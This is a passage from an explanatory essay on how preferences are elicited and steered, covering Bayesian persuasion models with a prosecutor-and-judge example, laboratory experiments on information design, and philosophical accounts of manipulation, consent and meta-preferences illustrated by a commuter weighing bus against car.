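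The training results are less surprising than they look, because participants trained in the first rule no longer had to say which path they preferred. Instead, they had to identify the path with the highest score so far, which someone can do without preferring it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for those who had learned the regret rule. So they seem to have followed the first rule without fully accepting it.

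Displaying the figures is a better test, because every group answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told participants to use the figures. Agreement with the first rule still rose by about 27 percentage points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions may also have taught people more about the reward function. They think this effect was small, because participants already understood the scoring. Also, if one group had just understood the scoring better, its judgements should have fitted both rules best, and that didn't happen.

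Rewording the question had a weaker effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with the first rule by about 10 points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no measurable effect on agreement with the second. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted judgements towards the regret rule instead.

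These experiments suggest that someone's stated preferences may change because she understands the question differently, even if she has learned no new facts about the world and has no new goals. A system that learns a reward function from her answers could then mistake an effect of the wording for something she values. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the reward function only because they had taught it to participants, and nobody can teach the commuter her *w* before finding out whether the film has changed it. They also held only the scoring of a game fixed, and didn't measure whether participants cared about the score for its own sake.

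## How far information alone can steer someone whose goals stay fixed

Economists who study persuasion avoid the problem of detecting a change of goals by holding the receiver's goals fixed. They assume that she reasons perfectly and ask how much a sender can change what she does by choosing what she learns. The standard answer, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is that he can often change it a great deal.

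In their model, neither the sender nor the receiver knows the state of the world at first, and both start with the same prior probabilities over the possible states. The sender picks a signal, a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state, such as a test with known error rates. The receiver sees both the signal and the resulting message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for her. The sender controls only the design of the signal and can't pay her, threaten her or hide the result.

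He can change her beliefs only in ways that make her posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to her prior, because an ideal reasoner can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her belief on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, because for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it.

### The prosecutor's test

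In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and he must by law report the full outcome.

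Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always established the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a test that comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 60 get a "guilty" result, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. Each of these 60 is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

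No test can get him more. Suppose the judge convicts a share *c* of all defendants. At least half of those must be guilty, or she wouldn't convict them, so 0.5 × *c* can't be more than 0.3, and *c* can't be more than 0.6. In any problem with two states and two actions like this one, the sender gets his way at most

prior ÷ threshold

of the time, where the threshold is how sure the receiver has to be before she does what he wants.

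The judge is exactly indifferent when she convicts, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption matters little. If she acquitted in a tie, he could use a test that flags 29 of the innocent defendants instead of 30, and she would convict 59 per cent of all defendants. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that in models with finitely many states and actions, the sender's payoff almost never depends on how the receiver breaks ties.

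The same method works on the commuter. Suppose again that the bus is fast on half of days and slow on the rest, and that the bus company chooses what its app shows her each morning. With her *w* at 2, the car costs 38 and the bus costs 35 on fast days and 52 on slow ones, so she takes the bus only if she is at least 82 per cent sure that it is fast. Without the app she always drives. The company's best app shows "fast" on every fast day and on about a fifth of the slow ones, and she then takes the bus on 61 per cent of days, even though her goals haven't changed and she knows how the app works.

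### A string over the graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph. Here, the horizontal axis shows the judge's probability of guilt, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The graph stays at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. A test that leaves the judge with one of two posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and the prosecutor's average payoff is the line's height at the prior. The line that is highest there runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge is sure of innocence, to the top of the jump. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

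For any other sender, we can imagine stretching a string tightly over the top of his graph. The string's height at the prior is the best he can do, and the gap between the string and the graph there is what he gains by persuading. If the graph bulges upwards everywhere, the string lies along it and he should reveal nothing. If it sags everywhere, the string touches only its ends and he should reveal everything.

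In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician sets policy at her best estimate of what is good for the public. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of what is good for the public and a fixed target his industry prefers. If the public good has more than half the weight, he should pay for a study that reveals everything, and if it has less than half, he should pay for no study. This holds however extreme the industry's target is. Yet studies paid for by an industry often seem to favour it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended audience isn't fully rational, lobbyists distort results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the example.

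A sender may also gain by being a little unpredictable. Kamenica describes a model of speed traps by the economist Edward Lazear, illustrated here with invented numbers. Twenty officers each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road. Speeding is worth $40 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the officers pick their miles at random each day, the expected fine for speeding is $20 a mile, so she speeds everywhere. If they always patrol the same 20 miles, she slows down only there. But if they announce a 50-mile stretch and spread themselves over it at random, the expected fine there rises to $40 a mile, just enough to make her obey the limit on the whole stretch.

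### What protects the judge

The prosecutor's test doesn't make the judge any more accurate. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 per cent of the time. A test that always revealed whether a defendant was guilty would make her right every time.

The commuter gains nothing from the company's app either. Her average cost is 38 with or without it, and would be 36.5 if it were always accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same with free trials of a product. The firm's best trial convinces some customers that the product isn't for them, and leaves the others only just willing to buy. A car dealer who tells some people not to buy a model becomes more credible to everyone else, and can use that credibility to capture the whole benefit of the trial.

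But whatever signal the sender picks, none of these receivers can expect it to leave her worse off. Someone who knows how the evidence came about can always ignore it and act as she would have without it. If she does something else, it is because, given the message, that serves her goals at least as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

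This guarantee covers only the judge, and not the people she judges. Without the test, all 30 of her mistakes are acquittals of guilty people. With it, all 30 are convictions of innocent people, who would have gone free if the prosecutor had investigated nothing. The guarantee can also fail when several people react to the same news. If everyone learned in advance whose house would burn down, for instance, nobody could buy fire insurance. And it compares the prosecutor's test only with having no evidence, when the judge might have preferred to order a test of her own. (Whether it is fair to steer her like this is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

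### Judges who trust the test too much

The judge's protection depends on her knowing the test's error rates. If she wrongly believes the test is infallible, the prosecutor can use one that returns "guilty" for every defendant. She then convicts them all and is right 30 per cent of the time, much less often than if she had never heard of the test.

A smaller mistake also makes her much worse off. Suppose she thinks the test wrongly flags innocent people half as often as it does. The prosecutor can then double the error rate from 3/7 to 6/7, and she will still think it is 3/7.

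| What the judge has | Guilty people convicted (of 30) | Innocent people convicted (of 70) | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| A test that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best test, with known error rates | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| A test she thinks makes half as many errors as it does | 30 | 60 | 40% |
| A test she wrongly thinks infallible | 30 | 70 | 30% |

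In the last two rows, she still wants just verdicts and still applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she believes about the test. So it's possible to lead someone to do almost anything without changing her goals, if she is wrong enough about where her information comes from.

### When sender and receiver disagree beforehand

The sender and receiver may also start with different priors. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study two people who openly disagree but would interpret any test result the same way if they knew the true state.

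In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat puts in effort equal to the benefit he expects.

| Benefit of the project | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. She can still expect a pilot study to raise his average effort, even though he is already more enthusiastic than she thinks he should be. Suppose the pilot shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, he is left with 1 and 2, thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1, and raises his effort to about 1.83. The politician thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the benefit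 isn't 1.5, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. If they shared a prior, no pilot could raise the average effort she expects, because it would have to equal his current effort.

The bureaucrat gives that result a probability of only 60 per cent, so he expects his average effort to stay at 1.7. He welcomes the pilot because, on the payoffs that Alonso and Câmara assume, he expects it to raise his payoff slightly, from 1.445 to 1.458. By the politician's probabilities, the pilot lowers the bureaucrat's payoff from 0.425 to 0.342, because he will probably work harder on a project that deserves less effort. By his own prior, he can't expect learning to make him worse off, but if that prior is badly wrong, someone with a better one can choose true information that will probably mislead him.

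Alonso and Câmara show that in models like this one, with at least three possible states, the sender can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of differing priors, including when the receiver is already more optimistic than the sender.

### Explaining facts the judge already has

A persuader with no new facts can still offer an interpretation of the known ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study receivers who find an explanation more convincing the better it fits the data, regardless of who proposes it or why.

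In the courtroom example, suppose that 20 per cent of defendants leave town before the trial, whether guilty or innocent, so leaving is no evidence of guilt. The judge knows this. One defendant leaves town, and the prosecutor tells her that guilty people always do, and that 3/7 of innocent people do. Under the prosecutor's explanation, the chance that this defendant would leave was 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, while under the true explanation it was only 0.2. If the judge adopts the explanation that makes the defendant's leaving more likely, she thinks he is guilty with probability 0.5, and convicts.

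The prosecutor can't use the same method to convict a defendant who stays in town. Under the true explanation, the probability of staying is 0.8. Under any explanation that makes a defendant who stays 50 per cent likely to be guilty, that probability is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The true explanation fits better, so the judge keeps it. She therefore convicts only the defendants who leave, who are 20 per cent of the total and mostly innocent, and is right 62 per cent of the time instead of 70.

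Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe the persuader's problem as a trade-off between how well an explanation fits the facts and how far it moves the listener's beliefs. The explanation that everyone leaves town would fit this defendant perfectly, but it would also make his leaving irrelevant to his guilt. They conclude that people who know the true explanation are most at risk of being misled when it fits badly, as it does when something unusual has happened. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help, because it pushes them towards explanations that fit so well that the data become uninformative. A defence lawyer could answer the prosecutor by saying that anyone would leave town. That would save this defendant, but the same reply would work even if leaving really were a sign of guilt. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam add that a persuader with several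 listeners does better if he can give each a different explanation in private.

In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide a persuader's effect on the receiver into an information component and a framing component. The information component is what she gains by replacing her own explanation with the true one, and the framing component is what changes when she moves from the true explanation to the persuader's. Here the information component is zero because she already had the true explanation, and the framing component is a loss of 8 percentage points.

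How worrying this is depends on how much data the judge uses. The prosecutor's story works only if she tests it against the current case alone. It implies that 60 per cent of her defendants should have left town, so it would fit very badly if she remembered that only a fifth of them had.

### Senders with less control

To reach 60 per cent, the prosecutor must also be able to commit to a test before he knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication could get him more than 60 per cent with a rational judge.

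Suppose instead that he knows who is guilty and can say whatever he likes. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis of it in 1982. As Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, a sender who always wants the same action will say whatever brings it about, so a rational receiver ignores him. The judge therefore acquits everyone. Cheap talk can work only if the sender and receiver share some goals, as when the commuter's friend just wants her to have a pleasant journey.

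Now suppose that the prosecutor can't lie but can keep quiet. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor can prove it, and does. The judge knows this, so she takes his silence as proof of innocence and always reaches the right verdict. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how far this reasoning can go. For example, if the makers of the leanest salad dressing print its fat content on the label, shoppers should assume that an unlabelled dressing is fattier. The makers of the second-leanest then have a reason to print theirs too, and so on, until only the fattiest dressing is unlabelled.

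| What the prosecutor can do | Share convicted | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say anything | 0% | 70% |
| Prove guilt or keep quiet | 30% | 100% |
| Commit himself to a test in advance | 60% | 70% |

The judge does best when the prosecutor knows everything and can only hide what he knows, whereas the prosecutor benefits most from being able to arrange in advance for both of them to know less.

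Shoppers are less suspicious of a missing label than this theory requires. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) describes Alan Mathios's study of salad dressings. Before a law made nutrition labels compulsory, the low-fat dressings had them, but a range of high-fat dressings didn't. When the law took effect, sales of the fattiest dressings fell, which shouldn't have happened if shoppers had already worked out what a missing label meant.

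Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment with several examples. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. A school's grading policy applies to all its students, and employers know what it is. These examples are reasonable but unusually rule-bound. Little thinks models with commitment are poorly suited to explaining most of the main findings about election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying, where it's hard to see what would stop a sender from changing his mind.

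### Running tests in private

The sender may not need to commit himself. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026, first posted in 2025) let him run tests in secret and show the receiver only the results he likes. He can't forge a result, but she doesn't know how many tests he was able to run. Arieli and Stewart find that under fairly general conditions he can still do as well as if he had committed himself.

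In their example, a company wants a customer to adopt a product that has an even chance of being good. She adopts it only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. With full commitment, the company could get her to adopt two times out of three (0.5/0.75). Suppose instead that it can always run one test and, after each test, has a 50 per cent chance of being able to run another. It uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes a fifth of the time, repeats it as often as possible, and shows her a pass if it ever gets one. If she knew the test had been run only once, a pass would make her 83 per cent sure. But she knows that the company may have hidden some failures. With repeated tests, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so seeing a pass makes her exactly 75 per cent sure, and she adopts. The company has to use a stricter test than it would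 with full commitment, because she allows for hidden failures.

Their result requires that the sender is certain, or at least very likely, to be able to run at least one test. It also requires that the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence in some way that the sender likes no better than the outcome of following the plan. A sender who wants the same thing in every state always meets this second requirement.

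Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a result less favourable to the sender. In their model he announces one test publicly and may then run others in secret. He can't do as well as with full commitment if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more tests he can run and he would be tempted to run them after his ideal public test. The two papers differ partly over what a receiver may conclude from evidence she didn't expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she can assume the worst of a sender who shows her an unfamiliar test, and fear of this keeps him to his plan. Dai and colleagues use a stricter notion of equilibrium. It isn't obvious which is more realistic. In both models, the receiver doesn't lose on average, because she understands that she may be seeing a selection.

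### Coloured balls in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by having students play the prosecutor and the judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen gave the sender two red cards and three blue ones, and the sender put each card into a red or a blue envelope. A computer then picked one envelope at random. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes and the colour of the one picked, and earned money for correctly guessing the colour of the card inside. The sender earned money if the receiver guessed red.

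In theory, the sender should put both red cards and two of the blue ones into red envelopes, so that a red envelope is equally likely to hold either colour. This is the best choice only if receivers guess red at least three-quarters of the time in a tie, and they do so only about half the time. Senders earn more by putting just one blue card in with the red ones, so that a red envelope is 67 per cent likely to hold a red card. In Nguyen's main experiment, with 84 participants, 80 paid rounds and only four ways of filling the envelopes, about 70 per cent of senders were doing this by the end. Receivers guessed as the theory predicts in 91 per cent of rounds. But in her pilot sessions, with six ways of filling the envelopes and 16 paid rounds, the senders' choices looked random. People seem to need a simple task and a lot of feedback before they find the best signal.

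Fréchette and colleagues gave senders much more freedom. In one experiment, 70 students played 25 rounds with an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender used sliders to set how often each colour of ball would produce a "red" or a "blue" message, and the receiver could see the settings. In theory the sender should always report a red ball truthfully and report half the blue balls as red.

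Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a sender is by the correlation between the ball's colour and what a perfect reasoner would guess from the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything. Over the last ten rounds the average was 0.41, fairly close to the theory's prediction of 0.50, but strategies varied widely. In 35 per cent of plays, senders chose something near the predicted signal. In 29 per cent they told nearly the whole truth, and in 24 per cent they said "red" almost regardless of the ball's colour.

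Receivers responded to the evidence, but less sharply than they should have. They guessed red 57 per cent of the time when red was the more likely colour, and 11 per cent of the time when it was the less likely one. A perfect reasoner would always have guessed red in the first case and never in the second. Most receivers behaved as if they guessed red once its probability passed some threshold, but only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the right one. Given how they guessed, the senders' best strategy was still to hide some of the truth, though a little less of it than in theory.

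In a larger experiment with 384 students, Fréchette and colleagues varied how firmly senders were bound by their settings and whether they could lie or only withhold information. In some sessions, a sender could secretly revise her settings after seeing the ball, with a 20 per cent chance that the revision would count. Informativeness fell from 0.43 in the public settings to 0.02 in the revisions when senders could lie, but rose from 0.83 to 0.99 when they could only withhold. Both changes fit the theory and are good evidence that people understand what commitment is for.

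Even when senders couldn't revise at all, they revealed more if they could only withhold information than if they could lie. The theory predicts no difference in this case, because senders can arrange the same mixture of knowledge and doubt either way. Fréchette and colleagues think that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning they act as if they couldn't commit themselves. Such senders always claim the ball is red when they can lie and reveal everything when they can't. This gives regulators a reason to make false claims harder even where the theory predicts no effect.

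Whether people discount a biased source enough seems to depend on the setting. Fréchette and colleagues review cheap-talk experiments in which receivers were too trusting, and disclosure experiments in which receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. In their own experiments, receivers were too sceptical when senders could lie but had largely committed themselves. They also cite a study by Aristidou and colleagues, which found that senders gained more at the receiver's expense by designing information than by offering money.

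Receivers in Nguyen's experiment and in the 70-student one had an exact description of how the sender's messages came about, which people rarely have outside a laboratory. Even so, some in the 70-student experiment took the messages partly at face value. When the evidence still favoured blue, they guessed red 21 per cent of the time after a "red" message and 5 per cent after a "blue" one.

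## When informing is manipulation, and when changing goals is fair

Informing people is sometimes illegitimate, and changing their goals is sometimes legitimate. The commuter example includes a case of each.

| | Fair | Unfair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | A friend tells her, correctly, that the bus takes 33 minutes. | The bus takes 33 minutes on Mondays and 50 on other days. A friend who knows this says only, "I took it on Monday and it was 33 minutes." |
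| Changing goals | She signs up for a course on climate change because she would like to care more about carbon. | Her phone plays an unpleasant tone, too quiet for her to notice, whenever she reads about emissions, until the thought of them upsets her and her *w* rises from 2 to 8. |

The friend who mentions Monday hasn't lied, and the commuter's *w* is still 2. But the commuter assumes that Monday was typical, estimates the bus trip at the equivalent of 35 minutes and leaves her car at home. Over a five-day week, the bus takes the equivalent of 35 + 4 × 52 = 243 minutes, compared with 190 by car, so the friend's true statement has left her worse off by the equivalent of 53 minutes. The course changes what she cares about, but it's hard to see who could object to it.

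Real conditioning is much weaker than the tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) warns that popular writers, and sometimes philosophers, wildly exaggerate what conditioning, hypnosis and subliminal messages can do. The tone is still useful as a clear case, because any account of manipulation should imply that using it is wrong.

### Misleading people with the truth

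Psychologists call the friend's trick "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. For example, a buyer asks a firm's owner about future sales. The owner expects no growth next year, but replies, truthfully, that sales have grown steadily for a decade.

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. More than half of the executives they surveyed said they had paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and many negotiators preferred it to lying. Paltering tended to get them a better deal than honesty did, but it also made the talks more likely to collapse and their reputations more likely to suffer. When judging it, people who had paltered pointed out that they had told the truth, while their targets focused on the false impression.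 Targets were especially critical when the misleading statement answered a direct question.

A speaker can even mislead without leaving anything out. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, insists on an expensive treatment. He has decided not to give it to her because she probably won't live long enough to benefit, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky. The two statements contain the same information, and she could have worked out either from the other.

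One defence of the doctor is that he had to put the figure in some form. Similarly, the friend in an earlier section could hardly describe the bus without affecting how much the commuter cared about carbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. In the same way, a speaker who can't avoid influencing people is still responsible for choosing his words to exploit that influence.

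### Getting round her reasoning

Gorin says the dominant view among philosophers is that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's capacity to reason. Bypassing explains what is wrong with the tone, which changes the commuter without giving her anything to think about. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the friend's trick of mentioning Monday, which works only because she reasons from Monday's trip to the rest of the week.

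This account also has trouble with some changes of goal that people ask for. Someone who is afraid of dogs may go to a therapist, who has her sit near a dog every week until the fear fades. She may have known from the start that the dog was harmless, so the therapy doesn't work by giving her a new argument. Because the account counts every influence that bypasses reasoning as manipulation, it implies that the therapist is manipulating her, even though she asked for the treatment.

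A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. That would cover the doctor's choice of words, but also much that seems innocent. A picture of a diseased lung may put off a smoker who already knows the risks. A candidate's suit may impress an employer at an interview, though it gives hardly any evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day.

### Putting a mistake into it

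Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if she dwells on something that matters less to her choice than what she is ignoring. On this view, the friend did wrong by trying to give the commuter a false belief about the other four days, and Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without reason.

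The test for manipulation is harder to apply to a change of goals, because we would need to know how much a person ought to care about carbon. In his 1996 paper, Noggle uses the influencer's own ideals as the standard. So if the designer of the tone believes that everyone's *w* should be 8, she isn't trying to give the commuter a faulty desire, so she isn't manipulating her. A teacher who privately thinks 8 is excessive would be manipulating the commuter by teaching her the course she signed up for. Both verdicts seem wrong. Other philosophers ask whether the desire really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks, but then someone has to say what the correct *w* is.

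The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a way to avoid this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. A manipulator can do this even by getting her to do what she ought to do, if she does it for the wrong reason. A noise the commuter can't hear is not a reason for her to give up her car, even if she ought to give it up.

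Manipulators also use pressure. Suppose a friend sulks whenever the commuter drives. He has made driving less attractive, much as her employer made the bus more attractive by paying her to take it. He hasn't told her anything false about the bus or changed how much she cares about carbon, yet many people would call the sulking manipulative. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to account for such cases by treating all manipulation as causing mistakes. He thinks manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That fits a commuter who thinks she should drive and gives in anyway, but not one who calmly decides that a peaceful friendship is worth a few extra minutes on the bus, although the friend has behaved in the same way towards both.

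### Hiding the influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They think such manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives.

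This account gives the expected answer in all four of the commuter's cases. The friend with the timetable and the teacher of the course both act openly. The tone is hidden, and so is the selection behind the remark about Monday. That remark exploits the commuter's tendency to generalise from one example.

But plenty of manipulation isn't hidden. Parents know what a teenager wants when he nags them for a new phone, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person is after. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intentions, if not his methods, but the teenager hides neither. Openness also doesn't always make an influence fair. Suppose the settings menu on the commuter's phone mentioned the tone, and the tone still worked on people who had read about it. The commuter could turn it off, which is an improvement, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

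### Not caring whether she sees a reason

Michael Klenk starts from the fact that manipulation can be open. His *(Online) Manipulation* calls manipulation careless influence, meaning that the manipulator chooses his method for some purpose other than showing the other person a reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone fits this account, because he isn't trying to show them why he needs one. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", since many manipulators plan carefully. Klenk also applies the idea to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to deceive anyone, but they don't choose what to share based on whether it is true.

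On this view, the friend who gives the correct timetable might be a manipulator too. Suppose he wants company on the bus and would have said anything to get her on board. He looked up the timetable, found that the truth would persuade her, and told her. He didn't care whether she had a good reason to take the bus, even though he gave her one.

Gorin accepts this kind of result and goes further. In his most extreme example, Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James didn't frighten him, exploit a bias or stop him from thinking clearly. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. In later work he describes manipulation as influence that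 deliberately fails to track reasons. James fits that description because he would presumably have argued for God's existence if that would have got him the money.

One could answer that James did subvert Jacques's reasoning, because he took advantage of Jacques's mistaken belief that a godless life isn't worth living. Gorin considers a similar reply, which holds that the purpose of reasoning is to find the reasons there really are, not just to act consistently on what one already believes. But on this view it is very easy to subvert someone's reasoning, because almost everyone has some mistaken values that a true statement could lead them to act on.

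The table shows how the four accounts apply to the commuter.

| What makes influence manipulative | Correct timetable | The remark about Monday | The course she chose | The hidden tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It bypasses her reasoning | Fair | Fair | Fair | Manipulation |
| It aims at a faulty mental state | Fair | Manipulation | Fair, unless the teacher thinks she will end up caring too much | Manipulation, unless the designer thinks she ought to care that much |
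| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Fair | Manipulation | Fair | Manipulation |
| It is indifferent to her reasons | Fair, unless the friend would have said anything that worked | Manipulation | Fair, if the teacher wants her to see why carbon matters | Manipulation |

No row matches the simple rule. The exceptions in the second and fourth rows come from judging the influencer's state of mind, and friends who would have said anything are common enough for this to matter. It seems better to separate complaints about the friend from complaints about his advice. The commuter has some reason to trust such a friend less in future, but no reason to regret taking his advice about the timetable. When he mentions only Monday, she has reason to do both.

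### What the prosecutor did wrong

The prosecutor in the previous section designed his test to get as many convictions as possible, but told the judge its error rates. On most of these accounts, he didn't manipulate her. She reasoned correctly, ended up with an accurate probability of guilt, and knew what he did and why. Only the last account counts against him, because he chose the test for the convictions it would produce. If he had let her overestimate the test's accuracy, he would also have given her a false belief and hidden how he was influencing her.

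Something still seems wrong even when the judge knows the error rates, because the test leads her to convict innocent people she would otherwise have acquitted. Two views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy help explain this. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right, and the obvious candidate here is a defendant's right to a fair investigation. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. A prosecutor is supposed to seek justice, whereas nobody expects a car dealer to recommend a rival's car. On either view, the same kind of selective test could be worse in a courtroom than in a showroom, even if the judge and the customer understand it equally well.

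Calling something manipulation also doesn't settle whether to do it. Most philosophers would allow an interrogator to play on a terrorist's guilt to find out where she has hidden a bomb. Some think this is wrong in itself but outweighed by the lives saved, while others think it isn't wrong at all. On the first view, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work as well.

### Asking before changing someone's goals

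The most obvious difference between the course and the tone is that the commuter asked for the course. Consent also explains why the therapist who treats a fear of dogs does nothing wrong, although her method doesn't depend on argument.

Consent to a result isn't consent to every way of bringing it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative trick to stop her. He is helping her carry out her own decision and may be right to do so, but it still seems he should have used an honest method if there was one. The same goes for the tone, even if the commuter has said she wishes she cared more about carbon.

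People also can't fully understand some changes before they happen, as Paul argued about parenthood. And many good changes happen without consent, as when parents raise a baby to care about animals. Falling in love changes what a person wants about as much as anything does, and few people would want to give formal consent first. Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative.

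In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin (2022) look to something less formal than consent, namely meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, often change people's tastes while learning them. But users want some of these changes, and may be trying to bring them about. So Ashton and Franklin argue that to avoid manipulating its users, a system has to take account of how they want their tastes to change, and can't simply keep those tastes as they are.

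Suppose two people start watching more opera because a service keeps recommending it. One has always wished she liked opera, and the other would rather have kept his evenings for football. The service has changed both their tastes in the same way, but only he has grounds for complaint. Meta-preferences can also be about how a preference is changed. The commuter may want to care more about carbon if that comes from learning about floods, but not if it comes from a noise.

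This seems to be the best explanation of why the course is fair, and it doesn't require anyone to know the correct *w*. But someone has to find out the commuter's meta-preferences. People have even less practice at stating these than at pricing chocolates, so they may construct them on the spot, and they will probably answer "Would you like to broaden your tastes?" differently from "May we change what you like?"

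### When the influence produces its own approval

If nobody could have agreed to a change in advance, we can ask the person afterwards whether she is glad of it, but the influence may also have produced her answer, as with the recruit to a cult. Gorin recalls a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean wants a lecturer called Beth to work harder. The dean hires psychologists, who brainwash her into valuing hard work and remove the values that were holding her back. Beth would presumably now say that she is glad to be so productive, and a thorough enough manipulator would make her glad about the brainwashing too.

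Meta-preferences have the same problem, because they can change like any other preferences. If the commuter's phone could make her care about carbon, it could also make her want to be someone who cares about it.

One reply is to trust only the person's judgement from before the change. This protects Beth, who never wanted to be changed. But it would also rule out a friendship that cured a man of his racism if he would have objected to it beforehand, and it gives no answer for a baby, who has no earlier judgement to consult.

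The philosopher John Christman has a better reply, which looks at how the desire came about. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it after thinking about the process that produced it, provided that process didn't damage her ability to think about it. We could tell the commuter about the tone and see whether she still wants to weigh carbon at 8. Many people would be horrified and try to return to their earlier preferences. If we told her that she cares about carbon because she took a course and read about floods, she probably wouldn't mind.

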